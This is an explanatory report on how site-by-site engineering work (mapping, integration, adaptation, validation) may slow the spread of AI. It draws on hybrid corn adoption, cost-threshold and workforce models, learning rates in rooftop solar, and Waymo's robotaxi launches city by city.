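# Site-by-site engineering in AI deployment and the pace of economic transformation

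## What per-site engineering is and why it might limit the spread of AI

Per-site engineering is the skilled work that people must do separately for each place they use a technology. Before an AI system that drives safely in one city can operate in another, someone has to record the streets, learn the peculiarities of local traffic, and gather evidence that the car can handle them. Similarly, a factory that buys a robot arm still needs engineers to make it do a particular job. Economists and AI forecasters care about this work because it might slow the spread of AI, however capable the systems become.

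A site is a setting, such as a city, a factory cell, a company or a hospital, that a single round of local engineering work can cover. A bank is one site if engineers can connect a program to its records once and every branch can then use it, but if each branch keeps its records in its own way, each branch is a separate site.

### Four kinds of local work

Engineers usually begin by mapping or describing the site. In August 2026 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was about to do this in a German city. Specialist drivers would sit at the wheel while the cars mapped the streets, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

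Integration means connecting a system to a site's existing equipment, data, permissions and procedures. A company that wants an AI agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps) to pay its invoices must give it access to the accounts system, limit what it may spend, and write down who must approve large payments. Much of that information may be known only to the accounts staff.

Some sites require adaptation, which means changing the system itself to suit the place. Waymo (2025) describes how, in each new city, it compares its driving with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities, and refines the AI where necessary.

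Validation means gathering evidence that a system is safe and accurate enough in the setting where people will use it. When Waymo (2026) announced driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, it limited the first trips to its employees, with public rides to follow.

In practice the four categories overlap. Waymo's comparison with a baseline, for example, both tests the car and shows what needs adapting. Dividing the hours among the categories would therefore be partly arbitrary, and the total per site matters more.

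### Four kinds of cost

Development cost is the one-off cost of building a system, shared across all its sites. Setup cost is the one-off cost of getting the system to work at one site. Upkeep is the recurring skilled work that keeps it working there as the site changes, for example when a street closes or a supplier alters the shape of a part. Running cost is the cost of what each use consumes, such as electricity and computing time, and involves no skilled local work.

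As a product gains customers, the development cost per customer falls, but the setup cost at each site does not. Suppose, using invented figures, that a product costs $100 million to develop and $200,000 to set up at each customer's site. With ten customers, each one's share of the development cost is $10 million, and setup adds little to the total. With 10,000 customers, the share falls to $10,000, and setup costs twenty times as much.

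A consumer chatbot is at one end of the range. Its developer spends enormous sums on training and every answer uses some computing time, but users set it up by opening a web page, so nobody needs to visit them. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND.

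A robot cell, a guarded work area where one or more robot arms weld, load or pack, needs a lot of engineering at each site. The arm is a standard product, so many buyers share its development cost. But each buyer also needs a gripper that suits its parts, fixtures that hold the parts still, a program for the motions, a link to the machines on either side, and a check that the cell cannot injure anyone. Electricity costs little, but the cell needs upkeep whenever the product changes.

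The proportions depend on how the model is used, not on the model itself. Applying the model behind that chatbot to a company's own contracts, under the company's own rules, adds a setup cost.

### Hybrid corn

The best-known study of a technology that needed local work is *Hybrid Corn* (*Econometrica*, 1957), in which the economist Zvi Griliches asked why American farmers took up hybrid corn so much earlier in some states than in others.

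To make a hybrid, a breeder fertilises corn plants with their own pollen for four or more years, which gives weak but uniform lines, and then crosses unrelated lines to restore vigour. Some crosses outyield the older "open-pollinated" corn, which the wind fertilised and farmers grew from saved seed. Farmers who switched commonly raised their yields by 15 to 20 per cent. But a hybrid suits a particular length of growing season, among other things, so a seed that thrived in Iowa could fail in Alabama, and breeders had to repeat the work for each area. Griliches's *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the dissertation behind the article, calls the new technique "an invention of a method of inventing".

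In the terms above, inventing the breeding method was the development cost, breeding a hybrid for one area was the setup cost, and the seed farmers bought every spring was the running cost. Seed companies also kept replacing old hybrids with better ones, which is the closest equivalent to upkeep.

Griliches separated availability, meaning when good hybrid seed for an area came on the market, from acceptance, meaning how quickly farmers then switched to it. For 31 states, he fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrids, which summarized each state's history as a starting date, a speed and a final level. The starting date was when hybrids reached 10 per cent of their final level. A speed of 1.0 means that an area goes from 12 to 88 per cent of that level in four years, and a speed of 0.5 means that it takes eight.

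| State | Starting date | Speed | Years from 12 to 88 per cent of final level | Final level (share of corn acreage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4 | 100% |
| New York | 1939 | 0.36 | 11 | 95% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 9 | 94% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 12 | 80% |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 7 | 78% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8 | 80% |

Georgia started twelve years after Iowa but then moved faster than New York or Kansas, which had begun much sooner. Its acreage was low in 1945 because farmers had hardly any suitable seed to buy, not because they were slow to adopt it. Starting late and moving slowly were separate problems, but late states tended to be slow ones too, with a correlation of −0.62 between a late start and speed across the 31 states.

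The 10 per cent mark is an imperfect measure of availability, since farmers must accept some seed before an area can reach it. Griliches checked it against the year official yield tests first showed hybrids clearly ahead in each area. The two rankings of areas agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.93), with an average lag of about two years.

Griliches explained delays like Georgia's by differences in the market from which a seed company could recover the money it spent on breeding a hybrid, since he thought that breeding one from scratch cost roughly the same anywhere. Companies therefore went first to the places with the most corn per acre of farmland, and a breakthrough made in Connecticut became a business in Iowa. When he grouped crop districts by starting year, the correlation between starting date and corn density was −0.82, or −0.94 without the Southeast, where public research stations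 were late and private seed companies met obstacles. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, adds that hybrids spread faster from east to west than from north to south, because the growing season depends largely on latitude and a hybrid could often be planted farther east or west without new breeding. One seed company divided the whole country into eleven zones, and these zones, rather than the states, come closest to being the sites.

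Later work has disputed the other half of the account, which concerns why farmers accepted the seed. Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, finds no clear economic advantage for hybrids in 1936. He credits the first wave of adoption to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture, whose secretary had founded the largest hybrid seed company, and the next wave to the droughts of 1934 and 1936. His argument does not dispute that breeders had to produce the seed area by area. Evenson and Kislev (2005) apply the same principle to the Green Revolution, the later spread of high-yielding crops, which also needed breeding programmes place by place.

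### The claim in four premises

Applied to AI, the worry is that most of the economy resembles Georgia in 1940: the method exists and nobody has yet done the local work. Set out as an argument, it runs:

1. Each new site needs skilled work before or while a system is in use there.
2. The work per site does not shrink fast enough as the number of sites grows.
3. The people or the time that the work takes are scarce.
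4. The economy changes only as fast as sites get set up, so this scarcity caps the pace of transformation.

Premise 1 is false for products that work as delivered, such as consumer chatbots. It can also be false for a site if someone has already worked on a similar one. For example, some corn lines bred for the Corn Belt also did well in the Southwest.

One could test premise 2 by comparing the hours of specialist work a company needs at its first, tenth and hundredth sites. If the hours fall steeply, the premise fails. Waymo, describing its routine, says the local peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city". This is the right kind of evidence, but Waymo is an interested party and gives no count. How steeply the hours must fall depends on the growth one has in mind. With a fixed workforce, doubling the number of new sites every year requires halving the work per site every year.

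The third premise combines a scarcity of skilled people with a scarcity of time, and the two have different remedies. Skilled people can be so few that one of them determines when a region starts. Griliches credits an early start in one corner of Florida to a single breeder, F. H. Hull. But workforces grow, as in one Iowa district where the number of seed producers entering the official yield test rose from five in 1935 to fifty in 1941. AI systems that could do the local work themselves would expand the workforce much faster than that. Elapsed time is harder to reduce, because hiring more breeders does not make a plant go through four generations any sooner, and some kinds of safety evidence build up only as a system is used.

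Even if the first three premises hold, the fourth can fail. AI used in one laboratory to design a better battery would change millions of workplaces that never installed AI. New firms might build themselves around AI systems from the start and take business from firms that are still integrating them. Or something else, such as regulatory approval, might be even slower, in which case extra engineers would not speed things up.

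The fourth premise also makes a stronger claim than the other three can support by themselves. Local work slows a technology's spread if it delays each site, and caps the spread if it sets a maximum number of sites per year that more money, more demand or a better model cannot raise. If 10,000 hospitals each need a year's work from one team, 10,000 teams can finish in a year, but 500 teams need twenty years. A better model speeds this up only if it reduces the work or does some of it. Teams can train other teams, so even a cap of 500 hospitals a year is temporary, and anyone who claims that site work caps transformation should specify how long the cap lasts.

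By this test, local breeding slowed the spread of hybrid corn but set no lasting limit on it nationally. It delayed adoption in Georgia by about a decade, but the hybrid share of American corn acreage still rose from about 0.1 per cent in 1933 to 96.3 per cent in 1960, according to official figures that Sutch cites. After the first few years, seed supply was seldom the limit, so Griliches attributed the speed of the switch within each area to demand.

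### Capability, deployment and transformation

The length of such delays matters in AI forecasting because forecasters often use one name for different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. Capability exists when a system with a given ability first appears, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people have integrated the ability into widely used products or workflows. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets or national security become measurable at a significant scale. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right.

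The gap between the stages has sometimes been long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. The median AI researcher surveyed in 2023 also expected a gap, with machines that outperform people at every task by 2047 but full automation of labour only by 2116. However, Sarma and colleagues warn that the wording of such questions greatly affects the answers.

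Per-site engineering may be one reason for the delay between a capable AI system and its economic effects. If thousands of slow installations have to come first, a government that plans retraining or changes to its schools can wait for signs of economic change; otherwise it has little time to wait. It can't count on the same delay for dangerous uses, which may need only a single user with a capable system.

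Sarma and colleagues describe two camps. One, which includes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, expects AI to spread rapidly because very capable systems will adapt to each organisation and remove the obstacles to their own use. The other, which includes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects regulation, liability, organisational change and physical infrastructure to determine how fast AI spreads, however capable the systems are.

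## How a cost per site limits the speed of spread

A company may lack an AI system because the system would not repay its cost there, or because it would but nobody has yet done the engineering work. Costs and gains determine which sites would benefit from the system on balance, while the number of engineers and the time they need per site determine how soon those sites get it.

### Which sites adopt first

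Adoption pays at a site when the expected gain exceeds the setup cost plus the present value of upkeep, which is the amount the owner would need to invest today to cover all future upkeep. Adoption usually pays at large sites first, because gains tend to grow with the size of the site much more than setup costs do.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system saves a company $1,000 a year per employee, costs $200,000 to set up and needs $30,000 of upkeep a year. If the company discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, endless upkeep of $30,000 a year is worth $300,000 today, which makes the full cost $500,000. The savings on one employee are worth $10,000 today, so the system pays in any company with more than 50 employees. In symbols, with setup cost F, yearly upkeep u, yearly gain per employee g and discount rate r, the threshold size is

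s = (rF + u) / g

Halving the setup cost lowers the threshold from 50 employees to 40. Halving the upkeep cost lowers it further, to 35, even though upkeep costs much less than setup in the first year. If half of all installations fail after the company has paid for setup, the threshold rises to 70.

The economic historian Paul David used a threshold of this kind in 1966 to explain why the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain, took about two decades to spread across the American Midwest. A reaper cost the same on a small farm as on a large one, but it saved more in harvest wages on a large one, so it paid only above a certain acreage. When wages rose relative to the price of a reaper, that acreage fell. The threshold and the number of farms of each size together determine how many farmers should buy. Even if every farmer has good information and acts on it at once, adoption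 rises gradually as the threshold moves down through the range of farm sizes.

Later evidence complicated the reaper example. *Beyond the Threshold* (Olmstead and Rhode, 1995) assembled new data on the early buyers and found that a surprisingly large number of them farmed on a small scale. Local markets and cooperative exchanges for reaper services let farmers spread the cost of one machine over several farms. The fixed cost was real, but David had divided it by the acreage of a single farm, when several farms could share a machine.

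Small companies can sometimes do the same with AI. If a thousand of them use the same accounting package in the same way, a vendor can connect an agent to that package once and sell the result to all of them. But unlike a reaper, which a farmer could drive to the next farm, a connection to one company's own records can't be reused at another company. Pooling therefore helps only to the extent that small sites are alike.

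The threshold also affects how much each new site adds to the economy. Company sizes in many countries roughly follow a pattern in which halving the size doubles the number of companies at least that large. Under that pattern, lowering the threshold from 100 employees to 50 doubles the number of sites, and lowering it from 50 to 25 doubles it again. Each step brings in the same number of employees, but the second adds twice as many new sites, so it takes twice the setup work per employee. A technology can therefore cover much of the workforce while most companies still lack it, and the remaining companies cost more per employee to reach.

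A company may put off a purchase that would already be profitable if setup costs are falling. A company that waits a year loses that year's net gain, but it keeps the interest on the setup cost and benefits from any fall in that cost. If setup costs are falling by 30 per cent a year, the threshold in the example rises to 110 employees, because r in the formula's setup term becomes 0.4 (the interest rate plus the rate of decline). A company with 80 employees would profit from adopting today but would profit more from adopting a year or two later.

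### How many sites a workforce can finish

Suppose every site wants the system. If there are E engineers and each site takes h engineer-years to set up, they finish E/h sites a year. With 10,000 engineers and two engineer-years per site, they finish 5,000 sites a year, so 100,000 sites take 20 years.

Twenty years is a long time for both numbers to stay fixed. If the yearly output of finished sites multiplies by a factor k every year, the total after T years is

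(E/h) × (k^T − 1) / (k − 1)

If the workforce grows by 50 per cent a year, k = 1.5. If the work per site halves every year, k = 2, and if both happen, k = 3. The table shows the running total of finished sites in each case.

| End of year | Nothing changes | Workforce grows 50% a year | Work per site halves each year | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 12,500 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
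| 3 | 15,000 | 23,750 | 35,000 | 65,000 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 40,625 | 75,000 | all |
| 5 | 25,000 | 65,938 | all | |
| 6 | 30,000 | all | | |
| Years to finish | 20 | about 6 | about 4.4 | about 3.4 |

(The formula is exact at the end of each year and slightly overstates the time in between.)

When output is growing, early progress is a poor guide to how long the rest will take. In the last column, a fifth of the sites would be finished after two years, and the rest would take less than a year and a half. An estimate based on the pace at the two-year mark, 15,000 sites a year, might be another five years.

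Growth also makes the number of sites matter much less. The fixed workforce would take 200 years to complete a million sites, ten times as long as 100,000. The growing workforce would need about 11 years instead of 6, or about 5.5 instead of 3.4 if the work per site also shrinks. Similarly, starting with twice as many engineers saves the fixed workforce ten years on 100,000 sites, but saves the growing one only about a year and a half. A forecaster who wants to know how long site work will delay a technology should therefore put more effort into estimating how fast the workforce will grow and how fast the work per site will shrink than into counting today's engineers.

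Experienced engineers have to train the new ones. If training each recruit takes half a year of an experienced engineer's time and the workforce grows by 50 per cent a year, training uses a quarter of the workforce's capacity, and the job takes about 6.6 years instead of 5.9.

American rooftop solar ran into this kind of throughput limit in 2025, when households rushed to install panels before a tax credit expired at the end of the year. Most installers had filled their annual capacity by October, according to pv magazine's *Expiring US tax credit drives record solar demand in H2 2025* (2026), which summarised data from EnergySage, an online marketplace for solar quotes. Yet the median quote barely rose, from $2.47 per watt of capacity in the third quarter to $2.50 in the fourth, according to EnergySage's *What historic policy upheaval revealed about the home energy market in 2025*. These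 quotes come from a single marketplace during one unusual rush, but they suggest that a shortage of site workers may lengthen waiting lists well before it raises prices.

### Upkeep and the ceiling

Running sites take up engineers too. If each one needs m engineer-years of upkeep a year, N sites occupy mN engineers, and only the remaining E − mN can set up new ones. The number of sites then grows at the rate

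dN/dt = (E − mN) / h

which reaches zero when N = E/m. Starting from no sites, the solution is

N(t) = (E/m) × (1 − e^(−mt/h))

Suppose the same 10,000 engineers still need two engineer-years to set up each site, but each running site also needs 0.1 engineer-years of upkeep a year, or roughly five weeks of one person's time. They can then maintain at most 10,000/0.1 = 100,000 sites. By the time 50,000 sites are running, half the engineers are maintaining them and the pace of new setups has dropped from 5,000 a year to 2,500. The engineers would have set up all 100,000 sites in 20 years without upkeep, but with it they have reached only 63 per cent of that number by then. Reaching 90 per cent takes 46 years, and the total keeps approaching 100,000 without ever getting there.

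The setup work h affects how fast the number of sites grows, but not the ceiling, E/m. Cutting h from two engineer-years to one lets the workforce reach 63,000 sites in 10 years instead of 20, but the ceiling stays at 100,000. Cutting upkeep in half doubles the ceiling to 200,000, although the workforce still needs about 28 years to reach 100,000. With no upkeep there would be no ceiling, and the number of sites would rise in a straight line until every site was done, however much work each one took.

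Setup work that has to be repeated counts as upkeep in this calculation. Suppose engineers have to redo a fifth of the original setup every year because sites change or vendors replace their models. That adds 0.4 engineer-years a year to each site's upkeep and lowers the ceiling from 100,000 sites to 20,000.

However, the cap rises with the workforce, so upkeep matters much less during a hiring boom than after hiring stops. If the workforce grows by 50 per cent a year, upkeep of 0.1 engineer-years lengthens the job from just under six years to just over six. In the seventh year there would be more than 110,000 engineers, and 100,000 sites would occupy only 10,000 of them.

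Rooftop solar has a high ceiling by this measure. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Solar Photovoltaic System Cost Benchmarks* puts the price of a home system without a battery at $2.95 per watt in the first quarter of 2025, and its operation and maintenance at $34 per kilowatt a year. Yearly upkeep is a little over 1 per cent of the purchase price, compared with 5 per cent of the setup work in the example above. That upkeep figure includes insurance, property tax, spare parts and the homeowner's time cleaning the panels, so the share for skilled labour is even smaller. AI systems in changing workplaces may need far more upkeep, and the ratio of yearly upkeep to setup is among the most useful numbers to collect about them.

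### Waiting time

If every site also needs an approval that takes nine months, an engineer can file one application and start on the next site, so the approvals run in parallel. Every site opens nine months late and the 20-year job takes 20 years and nine months, but the slope of the curve is unchanged. At any moment, 3,750 sites (5,000 a year times three-quarters of a year) are finished except for the approval.

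Hiring twice as many engineers halves the 20 years but doesn't shorten the nine-month wait, while a faster regulator shortens only the wait. Waiting therefore matters more as labour gets more plentiful. Nine months is less than 4% of 20 years but more than a fifth of the 3.4 years in the fastest case. If AI systems did nearly all the engineering (evidence on this possibility appears later in this report), fixed waits would make up most of the remaining time.

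The result depends on three assumptions, and real approvals often break at least one. The first is that engineers are free to leave during the wait. If two of them have to stay for nine months to supervise a trial, each site takes another 1.5 engineer-years of labour.

The approving office must also keep up with applications. If its staff can process only 3,000 a year while engineers submit 5,000, approvals limit the pace, and 100,000 sites take 33 years. The backlog grows by 2,000 applications a year, so after five years a new applicant waits more than three years. American solar seems to be in this position. According to *Solar Market Insight Report Q3 2026* (2026), from the industry's trade association, SEIA, permitting and grid-connection bottlenecks hold growth to about 44 gigawatts a year despite rising demand. Large plants make up much of the solar market, so this finding applies less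 to household roofs.

Finally, later sites must not depend on lessons from earlier ones. Suppose work per site halves with each year of experience engineers can draw on, but they learn nothing from a site until it has passed its nine-month approval and opened. Each halving then takes 21 months instead of 12, and the job takes about six years instead of 4.4, not counting the first nine months. Waiting for safety evidence can cause a similar delay if a regulator wants to see results from one group of sites before allowing the next.

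### Wright's law

So far the yearly halving of work per site has been an assumption. The usual way to estimate how fast a cost falls is Wright's law, named after an observation of 1936 about the cost of building aeroplanes. As *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a paper on investing in new technologies, sets it out, the cost of a unit falls as a power of the number of units ever made:

c = c₀ × (z/z₀)^(−α)

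Here z is cumulative production, and c₀ and z₀ are the initial cost and cumulative production. Each doubling of z cuts the cost by the same proportion, 1 − 2^(−α), called the learning rate. A learning rate of 20 per cent, roughly that of solar modules, corresponds to an α of about 0.32. At that rate, the second unit costs 80 per cent as much as the first, the fourth 64 per cent, and the hundred-thousandth about 2.5 per cent. At a learning rate of 5 per cent, the hundred-thousandth unit still costs 43 per cent as much as the first.

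For site work, z is the number of sites that engineers have ever set up. If 1,000 sites already exist and each takes two engineer-years, the fixed workforce of 10,000 completes another 100,000 sites in about 6.4 years with a learning rate of 20 per cent, and in about 15 years with a rate of 5 per cent. If 10,000 sites already exist, the same work takes 12 years at the 20 per cent rate, because fewer doublings remain. The earlier table's assumption that the work per site halves every year was generous, since it needs a learning rate of about 50 per cent when the total number of sites roughly doubles each year.

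It is harder to establish whether experience causes the fall in cost. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares Wright's law with the simpler rule that costs fall by a fixed percentage every year, whatever the volume. The two rules give nearly the same forecasts when cumulative production grows along a smooth exponential path, as it usually does, so it is seldom possible to tell from past data which is right. In AI deployment, if engineers get faster because they have done more sites, someone has to do the early, expensive ones, but if the reason is that each year's models need less fitting, a company can wait for the cost to fall without doing those sites itself.

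### Standard and customised technologies

Learning from experience also requires that the next unit resemble the last. Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, reviewed published learning rates for energy technologies and argued that design complexity and the need for customisation explain much of the difference among them. Design complexity means how many components a technology has and how far a change to one forces changes to others. Malhotra and Schmidt grade each characteristic on three levels, which for customisation are standardised, mass-customised and customised.

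Solar power is on two of these levels. Malhotra told the journalist David Roberts, in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, that a solar module is a standard product that looks much the same everywhere, whereas a rooftop system is mass-customised, because installers adapt the mounting and layout to each roof. Improving the insulation of an existing building is fully customised, since it depends on the building, the climate and the owner's taste. *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020), a summary from Malhotra's university, IIT Delhi, attributes slow learning in customised technologies to the fact that much of the knowledge behind them quickly goes out of date in a new context. In terms of Wright's law, ten thousand sites of ten different kinds may give an engineer about as much useful experience as one thousand of a single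 kind.

Malhotra and Schmidt therefore warn forecasters that, for complex, customised technologies, learning worldwide may be substantially slower than the spread of the technology in today's localised niche markets would suggest. An AI vendor whose first fifty customers are all American banks of similar size might see setup hours fall steeply, then jump again at the first hospital.

The comparison covers only twelve technologies, and the effect of customisation is hard to isolate. Several of the technologies with low learning rates, such as nuclear plants, are also very large and rarely built, which leaves few chances to learn. Malhotra calls the scheme a heuristic, and he and Schmidt note that existing measures of customisation differ. The scheme has since gained some support. *Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture* (2024) assigns learning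 rates to the parts of a new technology according to their complexity and need for customisation, using a method first checked against past data.

A technology can also become more standardized. Early wind turbines came in many designs to suit local wind conditions. Manufacturers later settled on common platforms and now vary mainly details, such as blade coatings for cold or desert sites. According to Malhotra, much of the learning consists of finding out what can be the same everywhere.

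### What happened to the cost of rooftop solar

Rooftop solar has the best long record of costs for site work alongside a standard product. The industry calls everything other than equipment "soft costs": labour on the roof, permits, design, finding customers, overheads and profit. *Documenting 15 Years of Reductions in U.S. Solar Photovoltaic System Costs* (Ramasamy, Zuboy and colleagues, 2025) gives inflation-adjusted benchmark costs per watt for American homes from 2010 to 2024. Over that period, the benchmark system grew from 5.0 to 7.9 kilowatts. Multiplying the cost per watt by the system's size gives the cost per home, which is a closer match to a cost per site.

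| Part of the cost (2024 dollars) | Per watt, 2010 | Per watt, 2024 | Per home, 2010 | Per home, 2024 | Change per home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | $3.28 | $0.40 | $16,400 | $3,200 | −81% |
| Inverters and other hardware | $1.30 | $0.99 | $6,500 | $7,800 | +20% |
| Installation labour | $1.43 | $0.21 | $7,200 | $1,700 | −77% |
| Other soft costs | $3.22 | $1.64 | $16,100 | $13,000 | −20% |
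| Whole system | $9.23 | $3.25 | $46,200 | $25,700 | −44% |

The standard product got much cheaper, as Malhotra and Schmidt would expect. Installation labour, the part most like site engineering, fell almost as fast. The remaining costs, for selling, permits and overheads, hardly fell per home and now make up half the price. Soft costs as a whole rose from 50 per cent of the total in 2010 to a peak of 68 per cent in 2017, and were 57 per cent in 2024.

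These comparisons are rough because the benchmark's methods changed. In 2017 the analysts began counting soft costs they had previously left out, which raised the soft share that year. From 2022 they assumed a more expensive type of inverter on every home, which lowered the soft share, and they modelled only smaller regional installers.

Better hardware explains part of the fall in labour. A more efficient module produces more power per square metre, so the crew installs fewer of them for the same output. Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution*, separated this effect from improvements in "soft technology", meaning installation practices and procedures. Hardware improvements lowered both hardware and soft costs. Soft technology improved more slowly, and improvements in one country did not spread easily to others, so the initial differences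 between countries persisted. Soft technology contributed only 10 to 15 per cent of the total decline in cost, according to MIT, where the researchers did much of the work. If AI follows the same course, most of the savings in site work will come from better models that need less fitting, rather than from engineers getting better at fitting them.

Actual prices are higher than the benchmark and vary a great deal. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *U.S. Distributed Solar and Storage* (2025), which covers systems that households bought themselves, gives a median price of $4.00 per watt in 2024, about the same as in 2023 after inflation. That price includes loan fees, which the benchmark leaves out. About 80 per cent of it went on soft costs and smaller hardware such as racks and wiring. Among the 100 largest installers, median prices ran from $2.70 to $6.50 per watt. Local markets and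 differences in reporting account for some of that range, but it is wide for an industry that had already put panels on millions of roofs.

The solar record also gives more realistic inputs for the earlier example. Over the fourteen years, labour per home fell by about 10 per cent a year, and other soft costs fell by about 1.6 per cent a year. If the hours of work per site fell by 10 per cent a year, the fixed workforce of 10,000 engineers would finish the 100,000 sites in about 11 years. If they fell by 1.6 per cent a year, it would take about 17.5 years, compared with 4.4 when the work halves every year.

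## Robotaxis and what must be done before a car drives in a new city

Companies that run robotaxis (taxis with no driver) work city by city, as rooftop installers work house by house, and preparing a city takes months. Robotaxi companies don't publish the hours of work each city takes, but they announce when their cars first drive without anyone at the wheel and when they open the service to the public, so we can measure elapsed time instead. Waymo has the longest record. Tesla and the British company Wayve are betting that a better model will let them skip part of the work.

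### From the first map to an open service

Waymo uses its first drives through a new city to make a high-definition map. Like an ordinary navigation map, it shows which roads connect, but it also records the shape of every lane, the kerbs and crosswalks, the position of each traffic light and stop sign, the speed limits, and which lane leads into which at a junction.

The car uses the map alongside its live sensors. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, Waymo calls the map a "mental memory" that helps most in poor visibility and at complicated junctions. The map already records the permanent street, so the car's computer can focus on changes such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

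Streets change, so maps need updating. Waymo says that an AI-driven system updates its maps continuously, and according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, its main driving model can produce high-definition maps from camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data. Cars in service could therefore gather most of the data needed for updates while they carry passengers. A new city has no cars in service yet, so the first survey must be done without them.

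Next, the car drives itself while a specialist sits at the wheel, ready to take over. Waymo compares this driving with a proven baseline, presumably its record in cities where it already runs without drivers. The comparison can reveal local driving habits. In Pittsburgh, for example, drivers often let the first car turning left go ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green, and a car that had learned to drive only in Phoenix might misread that.

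Waymo then retrains its model on the weak spots. An AI system called the Critic flags poor decisions in driving logs, and other software generates better versions of those moments as training examples. The company tests the retrained model in simulation before a safety review. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready*, improvements reach the cars through regular software releases. A lesson from Houston can therefore also improve driving in Phoenix, so part of the cost of setting up one city becomes a development cost that all cities share. That would explain why Waymo finds fewer local peculiarities with each new city.

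In an open-loop simulation, the simulator replays a recording and the surrounding traffic ignores whatever the car does. In a closed-loop simulation, the other cars react, so the test can show how a bad swerve affects them. Waymo relies on closed-loop tests, and can also change a recorded street scene to night or rain. It runs tens of billions of simulated miles, compared with millions of real miles a week. Simulated miles need computers more than staff, so this part of the work should get cheaper fastest. But Waymo also insists that nothing replaces driving with nobody at the wheel, because human supervisors and simulators can hide the situations that cause trouble.

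After the employees-only trips, Waymo invites riders from a waiting list, then lets anyone with the app order a car, and finally expands the service area.

Waymo did all of this in San Diego in under a year. In November 2025, the local news site SanDiegoVille (2025) reported that Waymo had added the city to its list and was training first responders and completing its permits. Waymo announced driverless rides for staff in July 2026. *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026), from the local public broadcaster, reported the final approval to start service in August. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported the first public riders at the start of September. Waymo opened the service to everyone on 14 October and extended it north to La Jolla two weeks later.

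### Depots, airports and rescue crews

Some of the work has nothing to do with driving. The company needs depots near its riders, where workers can charge, clean and repair the cars. When Waymo (2026) announced in October that it was preparing to enter Toronto, it began with local facilities and jobs, and aimed to carry its first riders there in 2028.

Robotaxi services need separate arrangements for airports. At Harry Reid International Airport in Las Vegas, Waymo's cars use dedicated zones on the ground level of two terminals. Waymo began serving San Antonio's airport in October 2026. Tesla's service area there includes the airport, but the company does not serve it (Schock, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi startet in San Antonio*).

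Police and fire crews must learn how to stop a driverless car, move it and get its passengers out. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) describes training with local first responders in each city. Such training is not always enough. CBT News' *Waymo launching driverless rides in four new cities* notes that the July expansion followed several recalls and a warning from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, about robotaxis getting in the way of first responders.

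Most of this work can be done during testing, and other firms can do some of it. Waymo is already teaching partners to run fleets. But a better driving model does little to speed up a depot lease or an airport agreement.

A new type of car also needs its own validation. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026) post of 8 July, the company has been running its Hyundai IONIQ 5 cars with a specialist aboard, even though the same driving software already works without one in other vehicles.

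### Are the launches getting faster?

The table gives the dates of Waymo's launches. Where Waymo announced several cities at once, the first column gives the month of the announcement, though some cities started a few weeks later. A dash means that the date is unclear or that Waymo had not reached that stage by late October 2026.

| City | Driverless, staff only | First public riders | Open to everyone | Months from driverless to everyone |
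|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Nov 2017 | – | Oct 2020 | 35 |
| San Francisco | Mar 2022 | – | Jun 2024 | 27 |
| Los Angeles | – | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024 | – |
| Austin | Mar 2024 | Mar 2025 | Mar 2025 | 12 |
| Atlanta | – | Jun 2025 | Jun 2025 | – |
| Miami | Nov 2025 | Jan 2026 | – | – |
| Dallas | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | Aug 2026 | 9 |
| San Antonio | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | Oct 2026 | 11 |
| Houston, Orlando | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | – | – |
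| Nashville | – | between Feb and Jul 2026 | – | – |
| San Diego, Tampa | Jul 2026 | Sep 2026 | Oct 2026 | 3 |
| Denver | Jul 2026 | Sep 2026 | – | – |
| Las Vegas | Jul 2026 | by Oct 2026 | – | – |

The last stretch has clearly shortened, from 35 months in Phoenix to 3 in San Diego and Tampa. Waymo also works on more cities at once. It announced driverless operation in five new cities in November 2025 and opened four of them to the public on the same day in February 2026, which Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) calls a first for the company. The number of cities open to the public rose from five at the end of 2025 to 14 by September 2026. In July, Waymo expected to open its next four cities to the public by the end of the year, and three of them opened within two months.

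However, these intervals leave out the mapping and supervised testing that come before the first driverless trip. The start of that work is hard to date. Google's cars first drove in Austin in 2015, but Waymo left the city in 2019 and came back in 2023. In San Diego, the early work took eight of the city's eleven months, counting from the announcement to the driverless rides for staff, although test cars had already visited in early 2025. There is too little evidence to tell whether this stage is getting shorter.

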